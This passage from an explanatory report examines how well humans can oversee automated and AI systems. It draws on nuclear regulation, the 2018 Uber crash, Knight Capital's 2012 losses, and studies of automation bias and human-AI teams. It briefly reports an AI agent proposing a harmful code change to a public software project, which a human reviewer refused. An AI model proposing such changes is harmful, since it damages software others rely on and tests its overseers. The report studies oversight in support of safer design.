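chance of failure = 1 − (1 − chance of error) × (1 − chance of running out of time)

If the other three conditions each hold 90% of the time, an overseer from the more varied group succeeds in 36% of cases with 60 seconds available, 67% with 120 seconds, and 73% with 240. Beyond that, extra time by itself adds almost nothing to the success rate, and the company would do better to improve the alert or the stop button. In practice, extra time may also help people judge correctly, but the simple product leaves out this effect unless someone adjusts the other figures.

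Each step's probability has to be estimated given the earlier steps, because people who notice a subtle problem may do so late and have little time left. A company therefore can't take a noticing rate from one experiment and a reaction time from another and combine them as if they were independent. A second chance to catch a mistake may also help less than it seems to. The NRC lets analysts count on a crew correcting its own mistake only if the crew gets a new cue, someone is responsible for watching for it, enough time remains and the mistake is reversible. It adds that second chances are never independent of the first. For example, a second bookkeeper who looks at the same screen is likely to miss the same forged invoice.

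### The 30-minute rule

British nuclear regulators also consider whether a fault develops too fast for the plant to depend on a person at all. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), sets the threshold at about 30 minutes. For faster faults, safety systems should start automatically and have enough capacity, such as enough cooling water, to keep the plant safe for those 30 minutes without help.

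Operators may still start a safety system during that half hour before the automatic controls do, or try to restore one that has failed. But they should not be able to switch off or weaken a system that is responding correctly while the signal that triggered it persists. The operators at Three Mile Island did this to the emergency pumps. It makes sense to treat these actions differently because starting a safety system unnecessarily usually does much less harm than stopping one that the plant needs.

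The 30-minute rule rests on the idea that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something has gone wrong, when many alarms sound at once and nobody yet understands the situation. ONR says the figure doesn't come from an analysis of how long operators take, and that any such estimate would depend on the event and the plant.

Some old American figures suggest how much difference this might make. The NRC's *Item B-17*, a review of whether plants should automate more of their operators' safety actions, assumed that automatic controls fail about once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators fail about once in 100 demands in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. These were rough assumptions for a 1982 cost-benefit calculation, so they don't show how reliable operators really are. The NRC eventually closed the matter without new requirements because it judged that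 better training, simulators and procedures had dealt with the concern.

To see how strict the British rule is, suppose that an alarm sounds and a pump must be running within 35 minutes. The operators would need 12 minutes to understand the problem and another 10 to start the pump, so they would probably finish at minute 22. But the plant's safety case, the written argument that the plant is safe, may not normally assume that they start before minute 30. They would then finish at minute 40, too late, so the pump needs an automatic start. If the deadline were 50 minutes, a manual start could pass, with 10 minutes to spare.

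ONR counts the 30 minutes from when the plant indicates to the operators that it needs a safety system. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA), whose standards for existing reactors ONR quotes, counts from the event that started the problem. Often the two moments nearly coincide. But if a leak takes ten minutes to set off an alarm, the WENRA rule covers only the first 20 minutes after the alarm, while ONR's covers the full 30.

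The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) suggests 30 minutes as a possible minimum for actions in the control room and 60 for actions out in the plant. When the control room sends someone to a valve, ONR expects at least 30 minutes for detection and diagnosis, plus the time to pass on the instruction, travel and do the work. ONR has no 60-minute rule, but the total may be more than 60 minutes.

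The rule has exceptions. Operators of simpler facilities, where few things can go wrong, may argue that it has little value for them. Operators of existing plants that don't comply can justify relying on early human action case by case, if they explain why automation isn't reasonably practicable and show that there is time to spare. ONR gives the example of a crane driver, who may get credit for reacting in much less than 30 minutes because the driver is already controlling the load, the few possible faults are all obvious, and the right response is always to stop the crane.

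### What carries over to AI

The definitions and the arithmetic carry over with little change. A company can plant a forged invoice, time how long a bookkeeper who doesn't know about it takes to respond, repeat this with her colleagues, and compare the results with the bank's deadline. It should also repeat the test when the agent gets a new model or new tools. Nuclear plants repeat their demonstrations partly to check that no change has made the old result invalid, and software generally changes more often than a plant's valves.

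The NRC is concerned that a fire can damage the gauges operators need to understand it, and that if several gauges share a power supply, one fault can make them all give wrong readings that look normal. It therefore wants operators to have a second, different source of information. The same problem arises if the bookkeeper sees only the agent's own statement that it has verified the supplier, because the mistake that caused the payment also makes that cue wrong.

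The number 30 doesn't transfer well to AI systems because regulators chose it for reactors, but the reasons behind it are more useful. A person watching one payment, with an obvious warning and a single button, is in much the same position as the crane driver. Someone who has to leave other work and find out what an agent has been doing for the past hour is more like a reactor operator in the first minutes of an accident, and needs far more time. Software can cause harm much faster than either person could react, as it has in trading and driving.

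The ban on cancelling automatic protection also suits limits that a machine can measure, such as a cap on the total that leaves the account in one day. It is less suitable for safeguards that depend on judgement. A filter that blocks suspicious payments will sometimes block legitimate ones, and somebody has to be able to release them. Reactor operators can usually tell from pressure and temperature whether the safety system should have started, but a bookkeeper may have to investigate a payment to find out whether the filter should have blocked it.

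Plants and AI agents differ most in how one can work out the time available. For a plant, ONR expects engineers to model the fault and the system's response. If they know how much water a tank holds and how fast it drains, they can calculate when it will be empty. An agent often makes errors that nobody anticipated, so nobody could have calculated how long those errors would take to cause harm. The company thought of forged invoices, but perhaps not of an agent that misreads a supplier's newsletter and changes the account numbers of forty other suppliers.

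Starting from the harm partly solves this problem. An agent can go wrong in many ways, but nearly all of those that lose the company's money end in a bank transfer, and the company can find out how long it has to recall one. This method works less well for harm that builds up slowly over hundreds of small actions. When nobody can undo an action, such as publishing medical records, there is no time to intervene afterward, so a person has to intervene beforehand, for instance during a holding period.

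When fire analysts can't model a fire in detail, they may assume that it destroys everything in a room immediately and that the alarm still comes late. If the operators have enough time even then, the details of the fire don't matter. Similarly, one can assume that an agent will immediately do the most harmful thing its permissions allow. An agent with unlimited access to the bank account then leaves the bookkeeper almost no time to intervene, however attentive she is. If it can send at most 500 euros an hour, she has most of a working day before the loss reaches 4,000 euros, and the company knows this without predicting what the agent will get wrong.

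## What happens when harm follows within seconds or minutes?

A cap of 500 euros an hour protects the company because it slows the harm down. A car in traffic or a system that trades shares can do harm much faster, and its overseer may have only seconds or minutes to intervene. Two accidents in the United States, one on a road in 2018 and one on the stock market in 2012, left detailed records of what the machine and the people did. Both systems are long obsolete, but the cases are still relevant because people don't react any faster now.

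### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 70 km/h. A safety driver sat at the wheel, on the loop, and was supposed to take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and cameras.

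| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; label: vehicle, not in the car's path | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Label: unknown object, standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Label: vehicle, standing still | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Label: vehicle, driving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Label switches several times between vehicle and unknown | Looking down |
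| 2.6 | Label: bicycle, standing still | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Label: bicycle, riding along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Label: unknown object, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Label: bicycle, in the car's path; one-second delay on braking begins | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Delay ends; alarm sounds; car plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
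| 0.02 | Driver's steering switches the system off | Steers left |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software failed to predict where she would go. It estimated an object's path partly from the object's earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's label. After each change, it treated her as a new object that was standing still or, a moment later, moving along with the traffic. The software was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers for that situation.

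When the software finally predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds were left. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second whenever avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of what the brakes could do on a good surface. The company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the software could check the hazard and the driver could take over, but the car didn't alert her when the delay began. Uber was relying most on the driver in emergencies that left her very little time. If braking within the limit could still prevent the crash after the delay, the car would brake. Otherwise, it would only sound an alarm and slow down gradually, even though braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

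The Volvo had its own factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber had both switch off whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. The car missed her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation was the manufacturer's own and assumed perfect sensors. However, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also re-created the scene on a closed track, where the same model of car either avoided a dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

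The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road one lap earlier. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor an automated system less carefully when it rarely fails. Improving the software can therefore make its remaining failures harder for an overseer to catch.

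The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for doing too little about complacency. Uber filmed its safety drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one. When it resumed testing, it brought back the second person and installed a camera system that alerts the driver and reports to a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

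### How long drivers take

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and start to respond. For comparison, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to respond across 520 experimental conditions in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies, nearly all in simulators. The studies measured the time from an alert or a visible hazard to the driver's first braking, steering or button press.

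Drivers' average time to take over ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across individual conditions, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. At the slow end, drivers had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry. When they had at most 8 seconds before a collision, or were told to react as fast as possible, they took 2.25 seconds on average. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds in studies that directly compared drivers with and without one in hand. Drivers took over about a second faster the second time than the first.

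The standard deviation of 1.45 measures variation between experimental conditions, not between drivers. We can estimate the variation between drivers from the studies in the analysis that reported both a mean and a median. Their means were about 12% higher than their medians, which implies a σ of about 0.48 if response times are lognormal. With a mean of 2.25 seconds for urgent situations, the median would be about 2.0 seconds, so roughly half of drivers would respond within 2 seconds and 92% within 4. The NTSB's conclusion that an attentive driver would likely have avoided or softened the crash therefore seems right, but if she had only 2 seconds, the low end of the NTSB's range, she would have had about an even chance of avoiding it.

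This estimate is probably optimistic. Most of the experiments gave drivers an alert, while the safety driver in Tempe had to spot the hazard herself. Researchers also left out participants who never reacted, which makes the average reaction look faster than it should. But people may react more slowly in a simulator because nothing can hurt them.

Drivers also take longer to respond when they have more time. In studies that compared a large time budget with a small one, drivers responded an average of 1.35 seconds later with the larger one. They may use the extra time to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. Response times measured in a relaxed test will therefore overestimate the time required in an emergency. Tests of emergencies record shorter times, but may miss that the fastest reactions can include dangerous steering. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes depend on the slowest drivers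 and that the averages in their study can't establish what time budget is safe.

### A car that stops itself

A car that can stop safely by itself doesn't need every driver to respond. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies this idea to cars that keep in their lane without the driver's input. It covers roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157* records that the regulation took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties. The first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the version in force from January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

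When the car meets a situation it can't handle, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over, and keeps driving in the meantime. It must strengthen the warning within 4 seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded, it begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", slowing down, switching on its hazard lights and stopping. Except after a severe failure, it must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre. At 130 km/h the car travels about 360 metres in those 10 seconds, and another 160 or so while it brakes at the usual limit of 4 metres per second squared.

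Ten seconds is enough for nearly everyone who is awake and paying some attention. In the situations that Zhang and colleagues rated as moderately urgent, drivers took 3.03 seconds on average to respond, so assuming the same spread, more than 99% would respond in time. A driver who has fallen asleep won't respond, so the car stops. When the need for a handover is predictable, for example at a motorway exit, the car must alert the driver early enough that it can stop before the exit even if nobody responds.

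The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking or deliberate head movements within the last 30 seconds. If it can't confirm this, it warns the driver, then issues a transition demand within 15 seconds. The car's own screens must then stop showing anything unrelated to driving. That rule would not have stopped the television show in Tempe, which was playing on a phone.

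In an emergency, when gentle or moderate braking (below 5 metres per second squared) can't prevent a collision, the car must act without waiting for the driver, braking fully if necessary. If the driver tries to switch the system off, the car may delay the switch-off until the danger has passed. Uber's software, by contrast, delayed its response when avoiding a crash required hard braking, and did not brake hard once a crash had become unavoidable.

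### Knight Capital, 2012

More time doesn't help much if people spend it looking for the fault while the damage continues. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, sent faulty orders for about 45 minutes and lost more than 460 million dollars. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the causes.

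Knight was installing new software on eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician missed one of the servers, and nobody checked the work. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, without testing how the move affected Power Peg. When orders with the reused setting reached the server the technician had missed, it kept sending out small orders after the customers' orders had been filled. It produced more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, or about 1,500 trades a second.

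From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". The market didn't open until 9:30, so anyone who understood the first email would have had almost an hour and a half to fix the server. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

At the opening, senior staff noticed a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell which source a position came from. Technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly. This made the problem worse, because those servers still had the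 old function, and new orders now activated it there as well.

Knight's staff had enough time to stop the system, since they only needed to know that it was trading on a huge scale without a good reason. They did not have enough time to work out how a missed server, a reused setting and a function from 2003 fitted together, which they had to understand to repair it. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident and that technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. If the loss had grown evenly, disconnecting after 5 minutes would have limited it to about $50 million.

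Disconnecting the order system could also have lost the firm business, because the system handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares and customers would have had to wait or go elsewhere. An employee who disconnects it over a false alarm may have to justify the decision. This is a good reason to agree in advance on when to disconnect, so that nobody has to weigh lost business against a runaway loss during the incident.

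Stopping doesn't undo what has already happened. Knight still had to get out of about $3.5 billion in shares it had never meant to buy and about $3.15 billion in short positions (shares it had sold without owning them).

### Limits that act before a person can

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up. At that morning's average pace, the account would have passed the limit in about a second. But nobody had connected the limit to the software that sent the orders, so enforcing it depended on a person knowing the figure, seeing the position on a slow screen and stepping in.

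Since 2011, the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, has required brokers to have controls that work before an order goes out. These controls must block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a set credit or capital threshold, orders with an implausible price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The SEC (2013) announced a 12-million-dollar settlement with Knight, its first enforcement action under the rule. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale advised brokers to have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. The European Union's rules for algorithmic trading, which have applied since 2018, also require limits on orders before they go out, a way to cancel all outstanding orders at once, and alerts to staff within five seconds of a problem.

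Unlike a pre-trade limit, which restrains one firm, a circuit breaker pauses trading for everybody. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, US exchanges normally halt trading for 15 minutes. They do so again at 13%, and at 20% they stop trading for the day. The pause starts automatically and gives people time to find out what is going on.

The index-wide breaker would probably not have stopped Knight, which was buying 80 stocks and selling 74 others. Since April 2013, US exchanges have also had price bands for single stocks. If a stock's price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for five minutes. These bands might have stopped some of Knight's trades, because its orders contributed to price moves of more than 5% in 75 stocks. They would have done less to stop its trades in stocks whose prices barely moved.

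People still make the important decisions, but they make them earlier. Somebody has to choose the 7%, the 2 million dollars or the point at which a car brakes automatically. They can take weeks to choose, test the choice against past cases and ask others to check it. In Tempe, Uber's engineers had already decided what the car would do in the last 1.2 seconds when they chose the delay and the braking limit. The American rule also makes a broker's chief executive answerable for such choices by requiring them to certify every year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" for complying, because of a drafting error nobody noticed.

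### False alarms and unforeseen faults

An automatic safeguard can do harm by acting when it shouldn't. Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable, since a car that brakes hard needlessly may be hit from behind. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed sudden braking. The NTSB accepted that a short delay may be reasonable in a system under development. It objected that Uber had combined the delay with a design that didn't brake when braking could only soften a crash, and had also removed other protections.

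Stopping the system may not be safe either. Regulation 157 requires the car to stop where the risk is lowest, but a car that can't change lanes may have to stop in its own lane on a motorway. In markets, traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that closed the market for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. This happened twice in the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the circuit breaker. Many people blamed it for speeding up the sales.

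How sensitive a safeguard should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Disconnecting Knight's servers needlessly would have lost it some business, while failing to disconnect them cost it 460 million dollars, so Knight could have tolerated many false alarms. The right sensitivity is less clear for a car, because needless braking and failing to brake can both kill someone, so better detection helps more than changing how readily the car brakes. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's label changes, stopped delaying the response to emergencies and left Volvo's own emergency braking switched on.

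The other difficulty is that people design safeguards for the faults they have thought of. Knight had a cap that blocked orders priced more than 9.5% away from the market, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the opening for the opening auction, including the 212 that caused the loss. In October 2011 Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send faulty orders for other reasons.

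Limits on the harm itself, like the invoice agent's spending cap, are less vulnerable to this. A cap on the firm's total position that blocked new orders would have stopped the Power Peg orders even if nobody remembered that Power Peg existed. But a cap only limits harm that somebody thought to measure. The invoice agent could send a supplier's confidential contract to a competitor without exceeding its spending cap.

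### Driving without a driver to take over

In driverless cars, nobody on board can make up for a gap in the safeguards, although some services have people who assist remotely. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum has adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives the adoption date as 24 June 2026. The Council of the EU had noted beforehand that changes to Regulation 157 were also on the session's agenda.

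The new rules require manufacturers to make a safety case, much as British regulators require of nuclear plants. A manufacturer has to show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and that the company has an organised way of managing safety, which Uber's test programme lacked in 2018. A companion regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads, followed by monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in use. Monitoring can reveal hazards the manufacturer did not foresee, though possibly only after one has caused a crash.

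## Do people notice when an AI is wrong?

Automatic safeguards are for faults that develop faster than a person can react. Many errors leave far more time, but a person has to notice them. For example, a bookkeeper who has until tomorrow to recall a payment will still lose the money if the forged invoice looks genuine to her.

Besides missing errors, overseers also reject correct outputs, as the research on algorithm aversion found, and this can cancel out everything they achieve.

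### Hits and false alarms

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a signal detection problem. The overseer's hit rate is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that she rejects, and her false alarm rate is the share of its correct outputs that she rejects.

Suppose an AI checks 1,000 scans for fractures and gets 900 right. A doctor reviews every scan. She corrects 40 of the 100 errors, a hit rate of 40%, and overturns 45 of the 900 correct answers, a false alarm rate of 5%. After her review, 900 + 40 − 45 = 895 scans have the right answer, so the hospital would have done slightly better without her. Although her false alarm rate was low, she introduced more errors than she fixed because the AI had given nine times as many correct answers as wrong ones.

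If a is the AI's accuracy, h the hit rate and f the false alarm rate, then:

accuracy after review = a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × h

This is higher than a only if the errors she removes, (1 − a) × h, outnumber the errors she adds, a × f. Rearranged, the break-even condition is:

h ÷ f > a ÷ (1 − a)

For an AI that is right 90% of the time, the hit rate has to be more than nine times the false alarm rate, but the doctor's is only eight times as high. The formula assumes that whoever rejects a wrong answer replaces it with the right one, which is automatic when there are only two possible answers. With many possible diagnoses, h should include only the errors that the doctor both rejects and corrects.

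The table shows what happens when the same doctor, with a hit rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 5%, reviews better and worse systems.

| AI's accuracy | h ÷ f needed to break even | Accuracy after her review |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 67.5% |
| 80% | 4 | 84.0% |
| 90% | 9 | 89.5% |
| 95% | 19 | 92.3% |
| 99% | 99 | 94.5% |

She greatly improves the results of a poor system but makes those of a very good one considerably worse. A hospital that tested her with last year's model therefore can't assume that she still helps after an upgrade. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025) warns that simply adding a human to a decision process doesn't ensure better outcomes, and this arithmetic is one reason why.

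Both of her rates depend on how well she can tell right answers from wrong ones and on her threshold, which is how suspicious she must be before she steps in. Signal detection theory measures the ability by d′ = z(h) − z(f), where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Her d′ is about 1.39, and a d′ of zero would mean she was guessing. With the same ability, she would be more useful if she stepped in only when she was more certain. Under the theory's standard assumptions, at the best threshold for this AI, she would correct about 19 errors, fewer than half as many as before, and overturn about 10 correct answers, leaving roughly 909 scans right. To find that threshold, she would need to know how accurate the AI is and how good she is herself.

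The calculation so far treats all mistakes as equally bad. If an AI error the overseer misses does harm M, and an error she introduces does harm W, the review is worthwhile when (1 − a) × h × M is greater than a × f × W. For this doctor, M only has to be 12.5% greater than W. The condition is far easier to meet with invoices. If the bookkeeper wrongly rejects a genuine bill, she rings the supplier and the company pays a day late, while a forged bill costs it 48,000 euros. So false alarms matter most when the overseer's answer replaces the AI's, and much less when she can only delay an action until somebody has checked it.

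### Why people accept wrong answers

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, lowers the hit rate. A person with automation bias may look directly at the evidence and still accept the output, unlike the safety driver in Tempe, who missed the danger because she was looking at her phone.

Doctors often followed wrong computer advice long before modern AI. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong computer advice on mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases. In a 2003 study of electrocardiograms, correct advice made physicians more accurate, but on the occasions when the advice was wrong, they did far worse than they had without any, so some must have given up answers they would have got right by themselves.

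Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a language model's fluent writing or its citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced software developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. People use these shortcuts because they are often right. But a language model can be just as fluent when it is wrong, so fluency doesn't help anyone find the errors.

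Physicians also frequently dismiss correct AI suggestions in favour of their own first impressions, and accept wrong ones that fit what they already believed, according to the review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. If a hospital only tells its doctors to be more sceptical, they will probably reject more correct suggestions as well as more wrong ones. They need what *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* calls trust calibration, which means adjusting how closely they check a recommendation according to how accurate it is.

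### 48 physicians and a failing AI

In most of these experiments, the machine is about equally reliable from start to finish. An overseer also has to notice when a system that used to work well stops doing so. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study of this problem that *npj Digital Medicine* published in November 2026. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help, while the researchers reduced the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, then to 50% and finally to 0%. In the last block, the researchers also mismatched the audio and visual cues.

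The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% when the AI was at its best to about 58% in the last block, when the AI was always wrong. At its best, the AI was more accurate alone than the physicians were with its help. In the last block, a physician could be right only by disagreeing with the AI, so the physicians in effect caught about 58% of its errors. This is close to the mammogram study, where physicians overruled 52% to 67% of the wrong advice.

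In both studies, the hit rate measures how often people both noticed an error and judged it correctly, which are two of the four conditions for a successful intervention. If people do both in 58% of cases, act in time in 90%, and have a working way to stop the system in 90%, the intervention succeeds about 47% of the time. The earlier calculation, which assumed 90% for every condition, gave 66%.

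Automation bias may not explain all of the errors in the last block, since some heart sounds are hard to classify with or without AI. Separating the effect of bias from that of difficulty would require knowing how well the same physicians classify the same recordings without AI.

Only six physicians (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse, and the share rose to 37.5% when they were asked directly. Most had therefore rejected many of its answers without concluding that it was failing, much as the call workers in Allegheny County made up for false scores one case at a time. Someone who judges cases one by one sees a series of disagreements, each of which could have its own explanation. A hospital that compared override rates across all its physicians would have a much better chance of seeing the change. Neely reports that the researchers recommend that organisations do this kind of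 monitoring across thousands of decisions. However, it works only if physicians override at least some of the errors, because a fault that everyone accepts does not show up in the override rate.

One group of physicians had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is meant to prevent anchoring, where people stay too close to a suggestion they see first. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it, but it didn't improve the physicians' performance in this study. In the last block, the group that judged first was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first.

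This may be because physicians who are unsure of their first answer treat the AI as a second opinion and defer to it when it contradicts them. If so, judging first would help only people who have good reason to trust their own judgement. But with only 48 participants, some of the 13-point difference could be due to chance. The result is therefore only weak evidence that judging first does harm, though it is a good reason not to rely on it.

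The study was also limited to a laboratory task that tested a single diagnostic skill, and 38% of the participants were still in training. The AI failed much more abruptly than most systems do in practice, which makes the result more worrying, because an abrupt failure should be easier to notice than a slow decline. On the other hand, a physician in a clinic can examine the patient again or order another test. The researchers call their findings initial evidence.

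### People and AI together

Single experiments with a few dozen people can mislead, so it helps to look at many together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as an overseer with the power of approval does.

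The results are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. People working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination scored 0.46 higher than people alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and 0.54 lower than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

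In one of the experiments, some participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and others classified pictures of birds. The AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks, so the break-even ratio was also the same, at 73 ÷ 27, or about 2.7.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In every hundred bird pictures, the AI made 27 errors, and people must have corrected at least 17 of them. With the hotel reviews, they overturned more correct answers than errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. People who judged 55% of the reviews correctly, barely better than chance, had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong.

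These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. As before, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.35. Better models have so far not solved this problem.

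The second of these figures rests on only 171 comparisons, because few researchers tested the AI alone. That omission is odd, since without such a test nobody can tell whether a reviewer improves the system. AI agents also searched for studies, screened them and extracted the data for the 2026 analysis, and the human checks on their work were small. Results varied widely between experiments, so the averages can't predict how a particular hospital or company will fare.

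The two analyses differ on explanations. In the earlier one, explanations from the AI made no significant difference. In the newer one, people gained more from AI that explained its answers. But this gain is measured against people working alone and could come from people following a good system more often, so it isn't evidence that explanations help them catch errors. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an explanation can be wrong, and can increase people's trust in an AI when they should trust it less.

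### When the AI is more accurate than its overseer

The losses in these experiments came mainly where the AI was better than the person, as is becoming normal in some kinds of work. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosis, including on real emergency cases, in a study published in *Science* in April 2026.

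Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports a larger gap. The company's system, MAI-DxO, works through a simulated case by asking for information, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis. On 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it found the expected diagnosis 83% of the time. Physicians found it 36% of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the physicians worked individually, without specialist teams, and that the simulation didn't measure patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a study in a Boston hospital.

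Suppose a hospital asked one of these physicians to check the system's diagnoses on 1,000 such cases, and that she is as likely to be right on the cases the system gets wrong as on the others. This assumption is generous to her, since she and the system probably struggle with the same hard cases. The system would be right in 830 cases and wrong in 170. She would know the correct diagnosis in 61 of those 170, but she would also disagree with the system in 531 cases where it was right. When they disagreed and one of them was right, the system would be right about 90% of the time.

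If the reviewer insisted on her own diagnosis every time, accuracy would fall from 83% to 36%. To improve accuracy, she would have to keep her diagnosis in most of the 61 cases where only she is right and accept the AI's in nearly all of the 531 where only the AI is right. She can't tell these cases apart using only her own opinion about the diagnosis. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises the argument of critics of human review, who conclude that such a reviewer adds noise. They are right on the narrow question of which disease fits the case file.

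The argument assumes, though, that the physician has only the case file and that the diagnosis is all she has to decide. At the bedside, she may learn that the patient stopped taking his tablets a month ago, which nobody wrote down. She then has a fact that the system lacks, as did the Australian compliance officers who phoned employers.

She can also consider what the patient wants. Even an accurate diagnosis from the system doesn't settle whether an 88-year-old woman should have an operation that might give her two more years or leave her in a nursing home.

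People can sometimes recognise a bad result even when they couldn't have produced a better one. A nurse who couldn't have worked out the right dose may still know that nobody gets ten times the usual one. A bookkeeper may not be able to spot a forged letterhead, but she can see that a company of six people doesn't need 48,000 euros' worth of printer paper. According to Out-Law, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in 2026 that a human reviewer had refused a harmful code change that an AI agent proposed to a public software project. Such successes don't show how often reviewers catch harmful changes, because the ones they miss may never become known.

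Plausibility checks catch gross errors but miss subtle ones, so a forger can get past them by asking for a plausible sum. But they also produce few false alarms, which matters more than catching every error when the system is very accurate. With a system that is 99% accurate, a reviewer who catches only one error in ten still improves the results if she overturns fewer than one in a thousand correct answers.

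This suggests giving the overseer a different question from the one the AI has already answered. She could ask what the file leaves out, whether the patient agrees and whether the result makes sense. The 2026 analysis offers some support, since people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, though the researchers caution that this is a correlation across experiments that differed in many other ways. There is still little direct evidence, because only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis had divided the work in advance.

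### Losing the skill

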